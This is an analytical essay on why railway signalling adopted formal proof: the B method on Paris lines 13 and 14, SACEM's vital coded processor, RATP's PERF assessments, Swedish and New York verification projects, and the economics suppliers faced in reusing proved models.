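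Sensors raise a similar problem. *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre, 2007) describes a controller for platform doors on Paris line 13. The controller had to detect from platform sensors when a train had stopped and opened its doors, because RATP didn't want to modify the trains. The B model covered only sensors that work normally. A separate team used a probabilistic model to work out how often disturbances could mislead the controller. Some of the frequencies in that model were estimates, which the engineers checked during an eight-month trial with about 96,000 trains. The paper describes the software as "error free (against its specification)", and the qualification matters because the proof couldn't show how often the sensors would be wrong.

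People are even harder to model. At a level crossing, the software can lower the barriers before a train arrives, but it can't stop a driver from going around them. The requirement that a car and a train never be on the crossing at the same time is therefore really a requirement about barriers and signals.

Railway staff can also override the equipment, and they need to, because otherwise one broken signal could block a line indefinitely. On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on near Bad Aibling in Germany, and twelve people died. Reichl (2016), in *Formal Methods for Verification and Validation in Railway*, notes that both trains had protection equipment that prevents drivers from accidentally passing a red signal. But a signaller had mistakenly used a substitute signal, which permits a driver to pass a red one. Proving the interlocking correct would not have prevented this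 accident, because the substitute signal exists to let trains move when the interlocking won't clear the normal one.

### A proved program that missed the platform

Sometimes the mistake is in the specification itself. Lecomte, in *The Big Picture*, describes train protection software that engineers had reverse-engineered from an older system. They worked out what its wired circuits did, wrote this down as a specification and developed software for a programmable controller. They proved all of the software, but the train couldn't stop precisely at stations, because the specification did not describe behaviour that would make it do so. (This is probably the metro autopilot that CLEARSY has mentioned elsewhere.)

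Suppose, for example, that the specification requires the program to apply the brakes as soon as the measured distance to the stopping mark is no more than the braking distance. The program does this, and every proof obligation is true, but it measures the distance only once per cycle. With a cycle of 360 milliseconds, a train travelling at 10 metres per second can go up to 3.6 metres further before the program reacts. It then overshoots the mark by the same distance, which is far too much if its doors have to line up with platform doors. The error is in the specification, which left out the delay, so a more careful proof of the same specification would not find it.

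If a specification error made a train stop in the wrong place, a tester would notice it on the first day. An error that shows up only in rare circumstances, such as when two trains approach the same points, is much more dangerous.

CLEARSY's *How to Model System Properties in a Software Formal Model* (2024) lists several other problems that can arise outside the program itself. The compiled program may differ from the source code, the processor may execute it incorrectly, or the hardware may fail. The engineers may have misdescribed the environment, or the staff may have the wrong operating procedure. A B proof from specification to code rules out only errors in the program. The rest need other methods, including the whole-system proofs that the operators in New York and Paris later paid for.

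Lecomte attributes line 14's success to the "energy" that people spent at system level, that is, on how the software fits into the railway around it. RATP's own team reported making 400 criticisms of the specifications, which agrees with this account. If signalling were easy to specify, line 14's specifications would not have needed so many corrections.

### Simple by nature, or made simple?

Some of the simplicity is inherent in railways. A train's position is just a distance along a known track, and the train can't swerve. Controlling which trains may enter which pieces of track, and when, is enough to prevent collisions. Engineering could not give a car or an aircraft this property.

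Engineers created some of this simplicity themselves. They divided the track into sections and installed a detector in each to show whether it was occupied or free, which turned the continuous position of a train into a row of Booleans. They also locked points mechanically, and later with relays, so that one lever or circuit could block another. These locks already followed logical rules, and programmers could reuse much of that logic when computers arrived.

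Engineers also limited what the safety-critical software had to do by designing the system so that a fault in the rest of the code couldn't cause an accident. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* gives figures for a typical automatic pilot, which has 45,000 lines in its B implementation and 110,000 lines of handwritten code in the parts that aren't safety-critical. More than two-thirds of the code therefore needed no proof. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but the safety-critical part is clearly smaller.

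The platform doors on line 13 are an even clearer case. RATP first considered pointing laser rangefinders at the track and using two independent image recognition programs to detect trains and their doors. Specifying what counts as an open door in every possible image would have been very hard. The engineers judged the plan too risky for a project that had to be ready within months. They chose ordinary infrared, laser and radar-type sensors instead, with software that recognises the order in which the sensors respond. A rule about the order of a few signals is easy to write in logic, so changing the design made the same task specifiable.

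They have simplified their proofs in the same way. CLEARSY considered modelling an entire signalling system, which would have required details such as the algorithm that measures distance travelled, the radius of curves and the width of tunnels. Instead, it wrote separate models of one or two pages, each for one part of the safety argument.

These features explain why proof was *possible* in railway signalling. Engineers could write down what the software had to do, the rules were stable, and the programs had a form that provers could handle. I think the closed domain is close to a necessary condition, since a team can't prove its software correct without first specifying what it must do.

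The ease of specifying the problem does much less to explain who took up proof. Points and trains work in much the same way in London, Berlin and Paris, yet most of the B work comes from a few French organisations. In 2021, SafeCap's developers called the industrial use of formal methods in railways "scarce" and typically limited to fairly simple interlockings on metros and other urban lines. They blamed the mathematical notation, tools that couldn't handle real interlockings, and methods that forced companies to change how they worked. These obstacles existed even though the problem was easy to specify.

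## What did the fail-safe tradition contribute?

The fail-safe tradition made signalling software easier to prove, because engineers could treat stopping the trains as the right response to almost any fault. It also led them to expect a demonstration of safety that they couldn't provide for early software. For SACEM, the Paris train protection system, the developers chose a computer that detected hardware faults but not programming mistakes, so the program had to be correct. Railways in Britain, Sweden and the United States shared the tradition but mostly relied on methods other than formal ones.

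### Signals and relays that fail safe

A fail-safe device is one whose failures leave it in a safe state. With old mechanical signals, the signaller pulls a wire to move the signal arm to "clear". If the wire breaks, a weight returns the arm to "danger". In a signalling relay, current through a coil lifts a piece of iron, which closes electrical contacts. If the current stops for any reason, the iron falls and the contacts open.

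*Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (Morley, 1996) describes how a track circuit detects trains by applying a low voltage across the two rails of a section. If the equipment detects the voltage, the section counts as free. A train short-circuits the rails and the voltage drops, so the section counts as occupied. A broken wire or a dead power supply also removes the voltage, so the section counts as occupied then too.

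*Microprocessor based safety system*, a patent for a railway computer, describes fail-safe design as relying on the laws of physics, such as gravity, and on an exhaustive model of faults. Engineers list every way a component can fail and make sure that each failure puts the system in a more restrictive state, which on a railway usually means that the train stops.

### A narrower property to prove

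A safe state lets engineers separate safety from punctuality. The toy braking program must never output "carry on" when the train needs more distance to stop than it has left. A program that always brakes meets this requirement, but anyone trying to run a train with it would immediately see that the train can't move. Engineers can therefore concentrate the proof on unsafe movements and leave delays to testing.

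The fail-safe tradition also allows the software to err on the safe side. If a computer can't determine exactly where a train is, it can treat every section where the train might be as occupied. Engineers then have to prove only that the computer never treats an occupied section as clear, which is easier than proving that its estimate is exact.

An aircraft in flight has no safe state equivalent to stopping the trains. No single rudder angle is safe in every situation, and switching off the flight-control computer doesn't help. So the specification must require that correct commands keep arriving even after a failure. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes how Airbus used pairs of computers in which one monitors the other. If the two disagree by too much, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over, so the designers have to get the takeover right as well as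 the calculations.

Railways have a similar problem when they want trains to keep running after a fault. *PADRE*, by Essamé, Arlat and Powell, describes a driverless line with a main computer and a standby for each section of track. Because of a transmission error, only the main computer registers a train entering the section. If the main computer then fails, the standby takes over with no record of that train and can authorise the next one to run into this "ghost train". With a single computer, an unregistered train would have stopped before entering. *PADRE* therefore bars the standby from taking over whenever its records may differ from the main computer's. If the main computer fails during that time, the trains stop.

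Morley argues that engineers of airborne systems may be *more* aware of the need for rigour because those systems have no safe state, which counts against the safe-state explanation. This argument seems right for faults that the equipment can detect. But a safe state doesn't help if nothing triggers the stop, and a program with a bug can clear the wrong signal while all the hardware works normally.

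### What signal engineers expected

Relay circuits already implement Boolean logic. In the miniature interlocking, signal A is green when `lockA`, `left` and `clear` are all true. A relay engineer would wire three contacts in series, so current reaches the green lamp only if all three are closed. (Contacts in parallel give "or".) If a wire in this circuit breaks, the signal can't show green. "Not" needs more care, because a relay that drops out because of a fault mustn't be taken to mean that route B is unlocked. An engineer can avoid this by using a relay that is energised when route B is unlocked.

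The American supplier General Railway Signal (GRS) built an interlocking computer that evaluates a list of Boolean expressions. Rutherford's *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking* says these expressions could directly represent relay designs proven over 50 years. The equations in an early Swedish computer interlocking also resembled Boolean algebra, although most of their variables could take more than two values.

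The expectation of a safety demonstration was harder to carry over to computers. Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for one of SACEM's developers, wrote in 1994 that the industry had fully mastered the safety procedures for electronic and electromechanical equipment but had nothing similar for computers. One difficulty was that nobody could list every way a microprocessor's thousands of components might fail. Shook (1986), in *Microprocessors in Fail-Safe Systems*, argued that engineers could instead list the bad outcomes, such as a skipped piece of program or out-of-date data, and design the system to catch those.

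### How the coded processor works

SACEM's developers took this approach with the vital coded processor. It runs one program on one processor and attaches a code to each number, so that calculation errors can nearly always be detected.

For example, suppose a program adds a braking distance of 30 metres to a safety margin of 5 metres. In a simplified version of the code, the processor multiplies each number by 11 and adds a small "signature" that belongs to that variable. If the signatures are 2 for the braking distance and 3 for the margin, the coded numbers are

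30 × 11 + 2 = 332

5 × 11 + 3 = 58

Their sum is 390, which is 35 × 11 + 5. The answer is 35 metres, and the remainder is 5, the sum of the two signatures. The remainder would be 5 for *any* braking distance and margin, so a tool can work it out in advance from the source code. Here is what happens when the processor makes a mistake:

| What the processor does | Coded result | Remainder after dividing by 11 |
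|---|---|---|
| Adds the two numbers correctly | 390 | 5 |
| Adds correctly, but one bit of the result flips | 262 | 9 |
| Subtracts instead of adding | 274 | 10 |
| Adds the braking distance to itself | 664 | 4 |

The check catches all three mistakes. It would catch any single flipped bit, because a flip changes the result by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 11. If several bits change at random, there is about a 1 in 11 chance that the remainder will still be 5.

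The real code uses a much larger number than 11. Dolle (2007), an engineer at Siemens, gives the formula for the version the company was then using. Each variable has an ordinary value X and a separate control part C:

C = −(2ᵏX mod A) + B + D

Here A takes the place of 11, k is a fixed whole number, and B is the signature. D changes every cycle so that the check also catches data left over from an earlier cycle. Adding 2ᵏX to C gives B + D plus a multiple of A, as in the example. With A around 10¹⁴, the chance of missing a wrong value is about 1 in 10¹⁴.

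Codes of this kind don't by themselves protect a program's choice between two branches (*Securing Conditional Branches in the Presence of Fault Attacks*, 2018). The coded processor has a separate mechanism for this, according to Chartier's *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems* (2007).

At the end of each cycle, a separate fail-safe device compares the signatures with the expected ones. If they differ, it sets all the outputs to their restrictive state, without needing to work out the right answer. Stopping is the default response to an error for codes with signatures, according to *A Brief Survey of Non-Residue Based Computational Error Correction* (2016), and it suits a train much better than an aircraft.

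The check also catches compiler errors. The compiler and the tool that predicts the signatures work from the same source code, but different people wrote them, so they are unlikely to share a fault. Siemens could therefore use an ordinary commercial compiler. Chartier gives a theoretical rate of 10⁻¹² dangerous failures per hour for the coded processor alone, and 10⁻⁹ when the transmission between train and track is included. Both are well within the SIL 4 limit.

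These rates don't include mistakes in the program. Suppose the train travels another 4 metres before its brakes respond, and the programmer forgot to include that distance. The program outputs 35 metres when it should output 39. But the tool predicted the signature from the same faulty source code, so the predicted and actual remainders are both 5, and the check doesn't detect the mistake.

Dolle writes that the coded processor by its nature gave no protection against design errors, and that this was why RATP wanted the stronger checks that became SACEM's formal proof. In Chartier's slides, too, the coded processor handles hardware errors and formal methods handle software faults.

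### Other railways with the same gap

If running a single program had made proof necessary, other railways that ran one should have needed proof too. Britain's Solid State Interlocking runs on three processors and disconnects any one that the other two outvote. But all three run identical software, so a bug would make them all give the same wrong answer.

British engineers nevertheless validated the generic program without a formal proof. According to Morley, they compared it with its written requirements, traced the flow of data through it, analysed what its modules did together and then tested it extensively. Some of this analysis was close to proof, but R. C. Short, the engineer who reported on it, considered a proof of the machine code itself intractable. The program was only about 20 kilobytes long and used no interrupts, which made it easier to analyse by other means. Rail Engineer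 reports that the system was later installed at more than 450 British sites, about 45% of the country's interlockings.

Proof could still have been useful. Morley built a formal model of the messages that two neighbouring interlockings exchange to set a route across their boundary. He found "moderately serious design flaws" and proved that a simple change would remove them with negligible loss of performance.

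GRS is a closer comparison because it also used coded data on a single processor. If its computer fails to produce a new set of correct check values every 50 milliseconds, a relay drops out and cuts power to the outputs, so the final safeguard is still a relay. The company had earlier worked on a control system with two computers running identical programs. Shook recalls a November 1977 meeting where people worried about how to assure that such programs were correct, but reached no conclusion. Switching to one processor didn't solve that problem. For the interlocking logic, GRS relied on the signal engineer to describe correctly what the interlocking should do, as signal engineers always had. Its tools then reconstructed the logic from the finished data so that the engineer could compare it with the original.

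I think the novelty of SACEM's task explains more of the difference than its hardware does. GRS could copy its logic from relay designs that had been in service for decades. SACEM had to run trains closer together than traditional signalling allowed, and Chartier says its functions required computers, so its developers had much less proven logic to copy.

### Two programs instead of a proof

Swedish engineers guarded against programming mistakes by having two separate teams write the program. Andersson and Hagelin's *Computer Controlled Interlocking System* describes an interlocking of this kind that began trial operation in Gothenburg in May 1978. Both programs ran on the same computer, and equipment outside it compared their results before any signal could clear. If only one team had made a particular mistake, the results would differ and the signal would stay red.

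A safe state helps this method as much as it helps proof. Suppose each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, independently of the others. Two programs that stop the trains when they disagree are dangerous only if both are faulty, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it could use three programs and follow the majority, but the majority is reliable only if at least two programs are free of faults. The probability that fewer than two are is 2.8%, so the railway has a lower risk with one program fewer.

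The weak point is the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, programmers wrote 27 versions of a missile-launch program from the same specification, and the versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions does increase reliability somewhat, but that it's hard to work out how reliable a particular system is.

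In several other experiments, the specification was the main source of shared faults. The two Gothenburg programs shared one description of the safety conditions. Signalling and traffic experts examined it in detail and tested it in a simulator, but an error they missed would have affected both programs. A proof against that description would have had the same weakness.

Bishop nevertheless considered diverse programs viable for interlockings, because interlockings have well-established requirements and mostly binary data, so two correct programs seldom disagree over rounding. These features also help make interlockings convenient to prove correct. Thales' *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90* also lists the ELEKTRA interlocking, which has two different software channels and is rated SIL 4. Diverse programming therefore gave railways a respectable alternative to proof that fitted the fail-safe tradition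 just as well.

Engineers can also combine these methods. ERCIM News' *Experimenting with diversity in the formal development of railway signalling systems* proposes writing two independent formal specifications, one based on relay diagrams, to catch mistakes that would go unnoticed in a single specification. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2023) describes a SIL 4 product that combines two processors with the B method.

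In Paris, the choice of hardware and the choice of method tended to go together. Chartier's slides on RATP's renewal programme pair the B method with the coded processor, and SCADE with redundant processors. Engineers who relied on a single coded processor may have felt a greater need for proof. But the pairing may simply reflect what the suppliers offered, since Siemens had been using B and the coded processor together for more than ten years.

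## How far did demanding operators drive adoption?

RATP probably did more than any other operator to get suppliers to develop train protection software with the B method. It funded the method's development into an industrial tool and then required Matra to use it on line 14. But when European procurement rules stopped RATP from insisting on B, the suppliers that didn't already use it chose other methods, and RATP itself had to arrange much of the proof. Operators in New York and Sweden have also asked for formal methods, though not in the same way.

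### From SACEM to line 14

RATP learned on SACEM that it couldn't rely on testing alone. According to *B* (Pelhate, 2001), a presentation by the head of RATP's safety software group, SACEM entered service a year late after formal work had exposed errors in its software. RATP then had good reason to want its next supplier to get the software right the first time.

In 1993 RATP funded the development of Atelier B into an industrial product, and in 1995 it required Matra to use B for line 14's train protection software, as Bonvoisin recounts. The order matters because B had no tools when SACEM's engineers used it, and proving line 14's software by hand would have been unrealistic.

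At least one supplier was interested in B before any contract required it. Alstom had already worked with Abrial on an internal set of B tools, which ter Beek and colleagues describe as the origin of Atelier B. The national railway SNCF and a public transport research institute also helped RATP turn the tools into a product.

Matra kept using B after line 14 opened. Pelhate reported in 2001 that the company used B on all its projects, even for parts that weren't safety-critical, and that it cost about as much as conventional development. He also listed metros in New York, Hong Kong, Lyon and Mexico among the systems that used B. RATP's requirement covered one line in Paris, but it left Matra with trained engineers and a working process it could use elsewhere.

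### Why RATP stopped insisting on B

In the early 2000s RATP began renewing the signalling on its older metro lines. European rules required fair competition for public contracts, but only Siemens (which had absorbed Matra) and Alstom used B, so a tender that required B by name would have excluded all other suppliers.

RATP therefore asked in its tender documents for proof by B or by another method with "an equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate. Read strictly, this wording still requires proof, so a supplier that offered a SCADE model and tests would have to add something like model checking.

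RATP's accounts differ on what became of the clause. Bonvoisin says RATP used it because it couldn't require B outright. Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, write that the clause itself "had to be removed". Both accounts could be true if RATP used the clause for some years and then dropped it, but neither gives dates.

The clause didn't lead more suppliers to adopt B. Some offered SCADE or Petri nets (a graphical notation for systems in which several things happen at once) but used them without proof. The new standard EN 50128 made this easier to defend, since it recommended formal methods but also accepted processes based on testing.

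RATP faced another obstacle besides procurement law. It tried modelling the principles of interlocking in B and found the approach unsuitable. According to Bonvoisin, this was because the language was too far from what signal engineers knew and no supplier developed computer interlockings with it. Even if RATP had been free to require B in its tenders, suppliers might not have adopted it for interlockings.

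### Proof tools for Ansaldo and Thales

Even if RATP couldn't choose how suppliers developed their software, it could have the finished software proved. It worked with the Swedish firm Prover Technology on Prover Certifier, a set of tools that combines model checking with proof by induction and works on software developed in the supplier's usual way.

RATP gave the tools to Ansaldo for the trackside computers on line 3 and to Thales for the interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12, and neither company had to change its development process. According to ter Beek and colleagues, engineers first ran the tools alongside conventional tests on the interlockings of line 3bis in 2009, before relying on them elsewhere. *Safety demonstration for a rail signaling application in nominal and degraded modes* describes the process Thales and RATP used, which covered the interlocking's behaviour both in normal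 operation and after failures.

This had an effect outside Paris too. After using Prover Certifier on metros, Ansaldo ordered it for main-line interlockings in Sweden, according to Prover Technology's press release *Ansaldo STS Standardizes on Prover Certifier for Safety Verification*. The release is weak evidence of how well the tool works, since it comes from the seller, but it is good evidence that Ansaldo bought it.

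### How PERF works

From 2002, French regulations required an independent assessor to examine the safety of urban rail systems. Although RATP could have relied on this assessor, it kept its own laboratory, a team of about 25 people that assesses safety-critical software before it enters service. In 2010 the laboratory started doing the proofs itself, with a method called PERF (Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model). *The PERF Approach for Formal Verification* (Bonvoisin, Benaissa et al., 2016) calls the method "non-intrusive" because it starts from the program the supplier has already written.

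An assessment goes roughly like this:

1. A translator converts the supplier's program from SCADE, Ada or C into HLL, a language designed for proof.
2. RATP's engineers write the safety properties in HLL. They also write down their assumptions about the environment, such as which messages can arrive from trains.
3. A tool reduces everything to Boolean variables and checks for overflows, undefined values and attempts to read beyond the end of a table.
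4. A solver tries to prove that each property holds in every cycle of the program.
5. If the solver finds a counterexample, the engineers work out whether the program, the property or an assumption is wrong. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, they add lemmas and try again.

Blanc and Ordioni teach the fourth step with a counter that goes up by one each cycle from 0 to 10 and then returns to 0. The program stores it in four bits, which can hold any number up to 15. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the counter is never 12. The property holds in the first cycle, when the counter is 0. The solver then assumes that the counter isn't 12 in one cycle and tries to prove that it isn't 12 in the next. This fails because a counter at 11 would go to 12. The real counter never reaches 11, but the solver's assumption doesn't rule 11 out, so the solver reports the property as indeterminate.

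The engineer can add the lemma that the counter is at most 10. The solver can prove this because the counter goes from 10 to 0 and increases by one from any smaller number. The lemma rules out 11, so the original proof now succeeds.

Another remedy is k-induction, which RATP's tools use. The solver assumes that the property has held for k cycles in a row, here two. To reach 12, the counter would have to be at 11, and at 10 one cycle earlier. But 10 is followed by 0, so no such sequence exists. The solver also checks the first two cycles, where the counter is 0 and 1, and this completes the proof without a lemma.

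### What PERF found and what it cost

Bonvoisin reported in 2016 that every use of PERF had revealed unsafe bugs that the earlier validation had missed, in time for the supplier to fix them. The systems checked included the onboard computers of line 5 and the train control system of line 13.

RATP is describing its own method here, and it doesn't say how many bugs there were or how likely they were to cause an accident. RATP's laboratory also does much of its work after the supplier has finished validating the software, so, as on SACEM, a different kind of second check might have found some of the same bugs.

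Bonvoisin also reports that replacing validation tests with after-the-fact proof reduced the total validation work by about 25%. The saving comes from later versions, when engineers can rerun the same proofs. The first use costs about as much as a conventional assessment because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of working.

How much proof saves depends on how often the software changes. In an invented example, the first assessment costs 100 units with either method, and each update costs 50 conventionally and 25 with proof. Without any updates, proof saves nothing. After two updates the totals are 200 and 150, a saving of 25%, and after eight they are 500 and 300, a saving of 40%. An operator that keeps a system for decades can benefit from this, but a supplier that hands over the software and leaves may not.

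The method has limits. *B-PERFect*, a paper on extending PERF to software developed in B, says RATP uses PERF "whenever possible". Blanc and Ordioni warn that the translators are hard to use on handwritten C and Ada, as opposed to code generated from a model, and that some proofs are slow or never finish.

A research project carried out with CLEARSY looked at the function that works out which pieces of track the trains occupy. The track description for one of the five zone controllers on line 5 took up 150,000 lines of HLL. The team replaced the actual track plan with rules that any valid plan must obey, for example that a set of points belongs to only one track section. They then checked the real data for lines 1 and 5 against these rules. A proof based on the rules covers every layout that obeys them, so the solver doesn't have to deal with all the details of one line.

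### New York asked for a proof of the design

New York City Transit awarded Thales the contract for a new train control system on the Flushing line in 2010. The operator decided to obtain a mathematical guarantee of the system's safety, and CLEARSY worked on the proof from 2011 to 2013. According to CLEARSY's *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc*, the proof covers three properties: trains can't collide, derail on unlocked points or go too fast.

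CLEARSY used Event-B, an extension of B for modelling whole systems, including equipment and operating procedures. A much simplified version of the argument against collisions assumes that the system calculates a stretch of track for each train that always contains the whole train, and that the stretches for different trains never overlap. If two trains collided, the point of contact would be in both stretches, which contradicts the assumption that they never overlap.

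The logic is easy, but the first assumption is strong. A train measures distance by counting wheel turns, but its wheels can slip, and messages about its position may arrive late. CLEARSY therefore studied Thales's design documents to find out how the system allowed for slipping, delayed messages, slopes and manually driven trains that pass a red signal. CLEARSY agreed each assumption with Thales and New York City Transit, and wrote it in ordinary language so that engineers could recheck it after any change.

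Thales was still designing the system at the time, so CLEARSY could recommend changes. CLEARSY's proof relied on assumptions about the software, but it didn't show that Thales's code satisfied them. Thales had to ensure that it did, and could do so without using a formal method.

New York's interest continued. In 2020 Battelle, the independent safety assessor for the Flushing and Culver projects, hired CLEARSY for the Culver test track, as CLEARSY's *New York City Metro* (2020) announced. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports that reusing the models halved the effort on a second New York project. (It calls the two projects "line 7" and "Flushing", which are the same line, so it isn't clear which project it means.)

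RATP borrowed the approach in 2016 for Octys, whose specification lets one supplier's equipment replace another's. Expert reviewers had settled some of the safety constraints between the parts, but no document explained why those constraints were needed, because the suppliers guarded their trade secrets. Bonvoisin says RATP worried that a future supplier might misinterpret them. An operator that mixes equipment from several companies therefore has a reason to want a system-level proof. No single supplier shares that reason, since each is responsible only for its own part.

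### Sweden and other railways

Sweden's rail administration, Banverket, first used formal methods for interlockings. In 1995 it started writing its safety rules as a formal specification, and as a test it had specialists verify the relay interlocking at Brunna, a small station near Uppsala with two sets of points. Eriksson and Johansson report in *Using formal methods for quality assurance of interlocking systems* that the check took a few minutes of computer time and found a dangerous design error that experienced reviewers had missed. Banverket then modified Brunna and 20 to 30 other interlockings of the same basic design.

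The interlocking could lock a route without reserving the extra track beyond its end, which protects a train that stops too late. In *An Interlocking Specification Language*, Eriksson and Fahlén say the error was obvious once someone had pointed it out, but it was hard to think of the traffic situation in which it mattered.

Banverket had also begun introducing small computer interlockings with much of the safety logic unique to each station. In 1998 it planned to make formal verification mandatory before any of these entered service. It is unclear whether the rule took effect in that form, but Swedish railways kept commissioning formal verification. *Formell verifiering av CST ställverk* (Larsson, Beylin and Helander, 2010) describes a series of projects in which Prover Technology verified relay interlockings around Stockholm. The client chose which area to cover and which relay faults to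 include. Ter Beek and colleagues list another project, from 2018 to 2020, for Trafikverket, Banverket's successor.

Banverket also used formal specification to clarify the requirements in a contract for the new interlockings. These were written in plain language and turned out to be ambiguous. Banverket and the supplier would normally have agreed on an interpretation, but the independent validator objected that taking part in such discussions would compromise its independence. All the parties then agreed to rewrite the requirements as a formal specification.

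Banverket believed that formal specifications would increase competition, because every bidder would know exactly what it had to supply. It wanted a common language for stating requirements, which any company could then meet in its own way. In Paris, competition rules worked against B, because RATP had named a development method that two companies had mastered.

Evidence about other operators is thinner. Since 2023, SNCF has had new interlockings from Hitachi and Thales formally verified, and the work was still under way in 2026. Ter Beek and colleagues also name Network Rail in Britain, Bane NOR in Norway and Canadian Pacific among the railways whose interlockings have been verified with Prover's tools. This shows that formal verification took place, but not who asked for it.

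Suppliers make broader claims. Prover Technology's *Infrabel Orders Prover ilock for Validation of Requirements for Level Crossing Systems* (2012) states that "leading railway infrastructure managers" require formal verification. The Belgian order it announces covered only a check of the requirements for level crossings before anyone built the equipment. Thales writes that tenders worldwide increasingly require formal methods, though nobody seems to have counted such tenders. It bids for signalling contracts, so it is in a position to know, but it was also promoting its own work on formal verification.

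### The three-condition rule

Drawing on their experience with B, CLEARSY's engineers write in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* that companies have little interest in formal methods unless a standard requires them, a customer requires them, or they make a process about ten times faster. Their examples are smart cards for the first condition, line 14 and the Flushing line for the second, and formal data validation for the third.

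The rule fits the start of the line 14 project well, but it fits later events less well. By 2001 Matra was using B on all its projects, at a cost similar to conventional methods, and it seems unlikely that every customer had demanded this, especially for software that wasn't safety-critical. Once a company has trained its engineers and built a library of models, it doesn't need a tenfold gain to keep using a method, as long as continuing is no worse than going back.

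Airbus is a counterexample from outside railways. It replaced some unit tests with proofs years before its industry's standard gave explicit rules for doing so, and it hoped to save 75%, a fourfold reduction. The rule is therefore too strict even for some companies that are just starting. The rule may reflect CLEARSY's work as a consultancy, since consultancies mostly meet companies that need outside help, often because someone else has told them to use a formal method.

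### Was RATP a cause or an exception?

RATP caused Matra to adopt B on an industrial scale, but RATP is an unusual operator. It runs 16 metro lines, so it buys signalling repeatedly and can use what it learns on one line when buying for the next. It also has about 2,500 people in engineering and its own software laboratory. A city with two metro lines may buy a signalling system once in a generation, and would struggle to judge whether another method had "equivalent proving capacity".

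The kind of demand also made a difference:

| Project | What the operator wanted | Who did the proof | Did the supplier have to develop its software differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris line 14 | Train protection software developed with B | Matra | Yes |
| Interlockings on Paris lines 1, 4, 8 and 12 | Proof of software developed in the usual way | Thales, with tools from RATP | No |
| RATP's assessments from 2010 | An independent check | RATP | No |
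| New York, Flushing line | Proof of the system's design | CLEARSY | No |

Only the first demand forced a supplier to change how it wrote software. The others were easier to impose because any supplier could bid, but they left most of the expertise with the operator or a specialist firm. PERF could stop if RATP closed its laboratory, whereas Matra kept using B after its line 14 contract ended.

The change in RATP's tenders is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of demand. Matra adopted B when RATP could insist on it. After RATP could no longer do so, Siemens and Alstom kept using B, but Ansaldo and Thales didn't adopt it for their Paris contracts. This suggests that a customer's demand matters most at the beginning. The comparison isn't clean, because the later contracts included interlockings, for which RATP had found B unsuitable.

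Where no operator is known to have asked for proof, the outcome varied with the supplier. Britain's Solid State Interlocking went into service without a formal proof of its generic program, and General Electric's engineers relied mainly on tests and static analysis in Rio. Calcutta, on the other hand, got software developed with B because GEC Alsthom had already decided to use it. (Tender documents are often confidential, so some of these operators may have asked for more than outsiders know.)

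Alstom's U400 is the largest case of this kind. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* says that it has a quarter of the world market for CBTC and that Alstom reuses its B models as much as possible from one metro to the next. Many operators that bought it presumably never asked for B.

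## What did suppliers gain from proof?

Siemens and Alstom kept developing software with the B method for customers who hadn't demanded it, so they presumably gained something themselves. The main gain was probably that one proof can serve many lines, because both companies sell a standard product and change mostly its data from one metro to the next. The long life of signalling systems mattered less than one might expect. A rival supplier cut its costs by using cheaper techniques.

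### One model for many lines

Around 2007, Lecomte put the two companies' combined share of the world metro market at 80%. Alstom's U400 (sold as Urbalis 400) had a quarter of the CBTC market and covered 1,250 km of metro line by 2020, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*. CLEARSY claimed in 2022 that the B method guarantees emergency braking on more than 30% of the world's automatic metros. These percentages measure different markets, so they don't show whether B's share has risen or fallen. All of them come from people at CLEARSY, which sells the tool both companies use.

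Siemens builds the computer for each section of track from one generic B model and data about that section. Falampim, Le-Dang and colleagues report in *Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB* that Paris line 1 and São Paulo line 4 used the same model. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms of the future* explains that, for the Roissy airport shuttle, Siemens needed only one program for the section computers and could install a copy for each section.

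A supplier that reuses a model can avoid much of the work of proof and of studying the specification. According to the slides for *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project*, proof took about 27% of the labour on the Roissy software, and studying the specification documents and asking questions about them took another 18%. Siemens accepted generated code that was about 10% less efficient, because generating it greatly reduced the cost of development.

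Developing the tools also took a lot of work, which several organisations could share. CLEARSY says it has put more than 100 person-years into Atelier B, roughly as much as SACEM's whole verification and validation effort. RATP, Alstom and Siemens all contributed, according to CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*. A supplier working alone could hardly have justified that much work for one metro.

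### When does a proof pay for itself?

A simple calculation shows why the number of lines matters so much. All the inputs are assumptions, in person-months:

| | Conventional verification | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the product | 200 | 300 |
| Each later change | 40 | 20 |

Proof costs 100 more at the start and saves 20 at each change, so it breaks even after five changes. The time this takes is

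years to break even = extra first cost / (saving per change × changes per line per year × number of lines)

A supplier with one customer who needs a change every three years waits 100 / (20 × 1/3 × 1) = 15 years. With ten such customers, it waits a year and a half.

Discounting makes the single-customer case worse, because a saving in ten years' time is worth less than the same saving today. One line saves an average of 6.7 person-months a year. Even if those savings continued forever, at a discount rate of 8% they would be worth only 6.7 / 0.08, or about 83 person-months today. That is less than the extra 100, so the supplier would never recover its investment. A supplier with ten lines would still recover it within two years.

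Line 14's software ran unmodified for at least 18 years, so cheaper re-verification can't have saved Matra anything there. Its gains on that line must have come from skipping unit tests, finding errors earlier, and building models and skills it could use elsewhere. Valancogne (2012) writes in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software and mission-critical systems* that B cost less than people had feared because developers reached a finished product sooner.

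Real figures for the saving per change are scarce. The operator RATP reported savings from PERF, its after-the-fact proofs, but these went to its own laboratory. The European project 4SECURail, cited earlier for its benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.05, also analysed costs and benefits for the buyer, in this case an infrastructure manager that uses formal methods to specify the interface between two radio control centres. Belli, Fantechi and colleagues (2022), in *The 4SECURail approach to formalizing standard interfaces between signalling systems components*, calculate that the manager breaks even if suppliers charge 40% less for later changes to the software.

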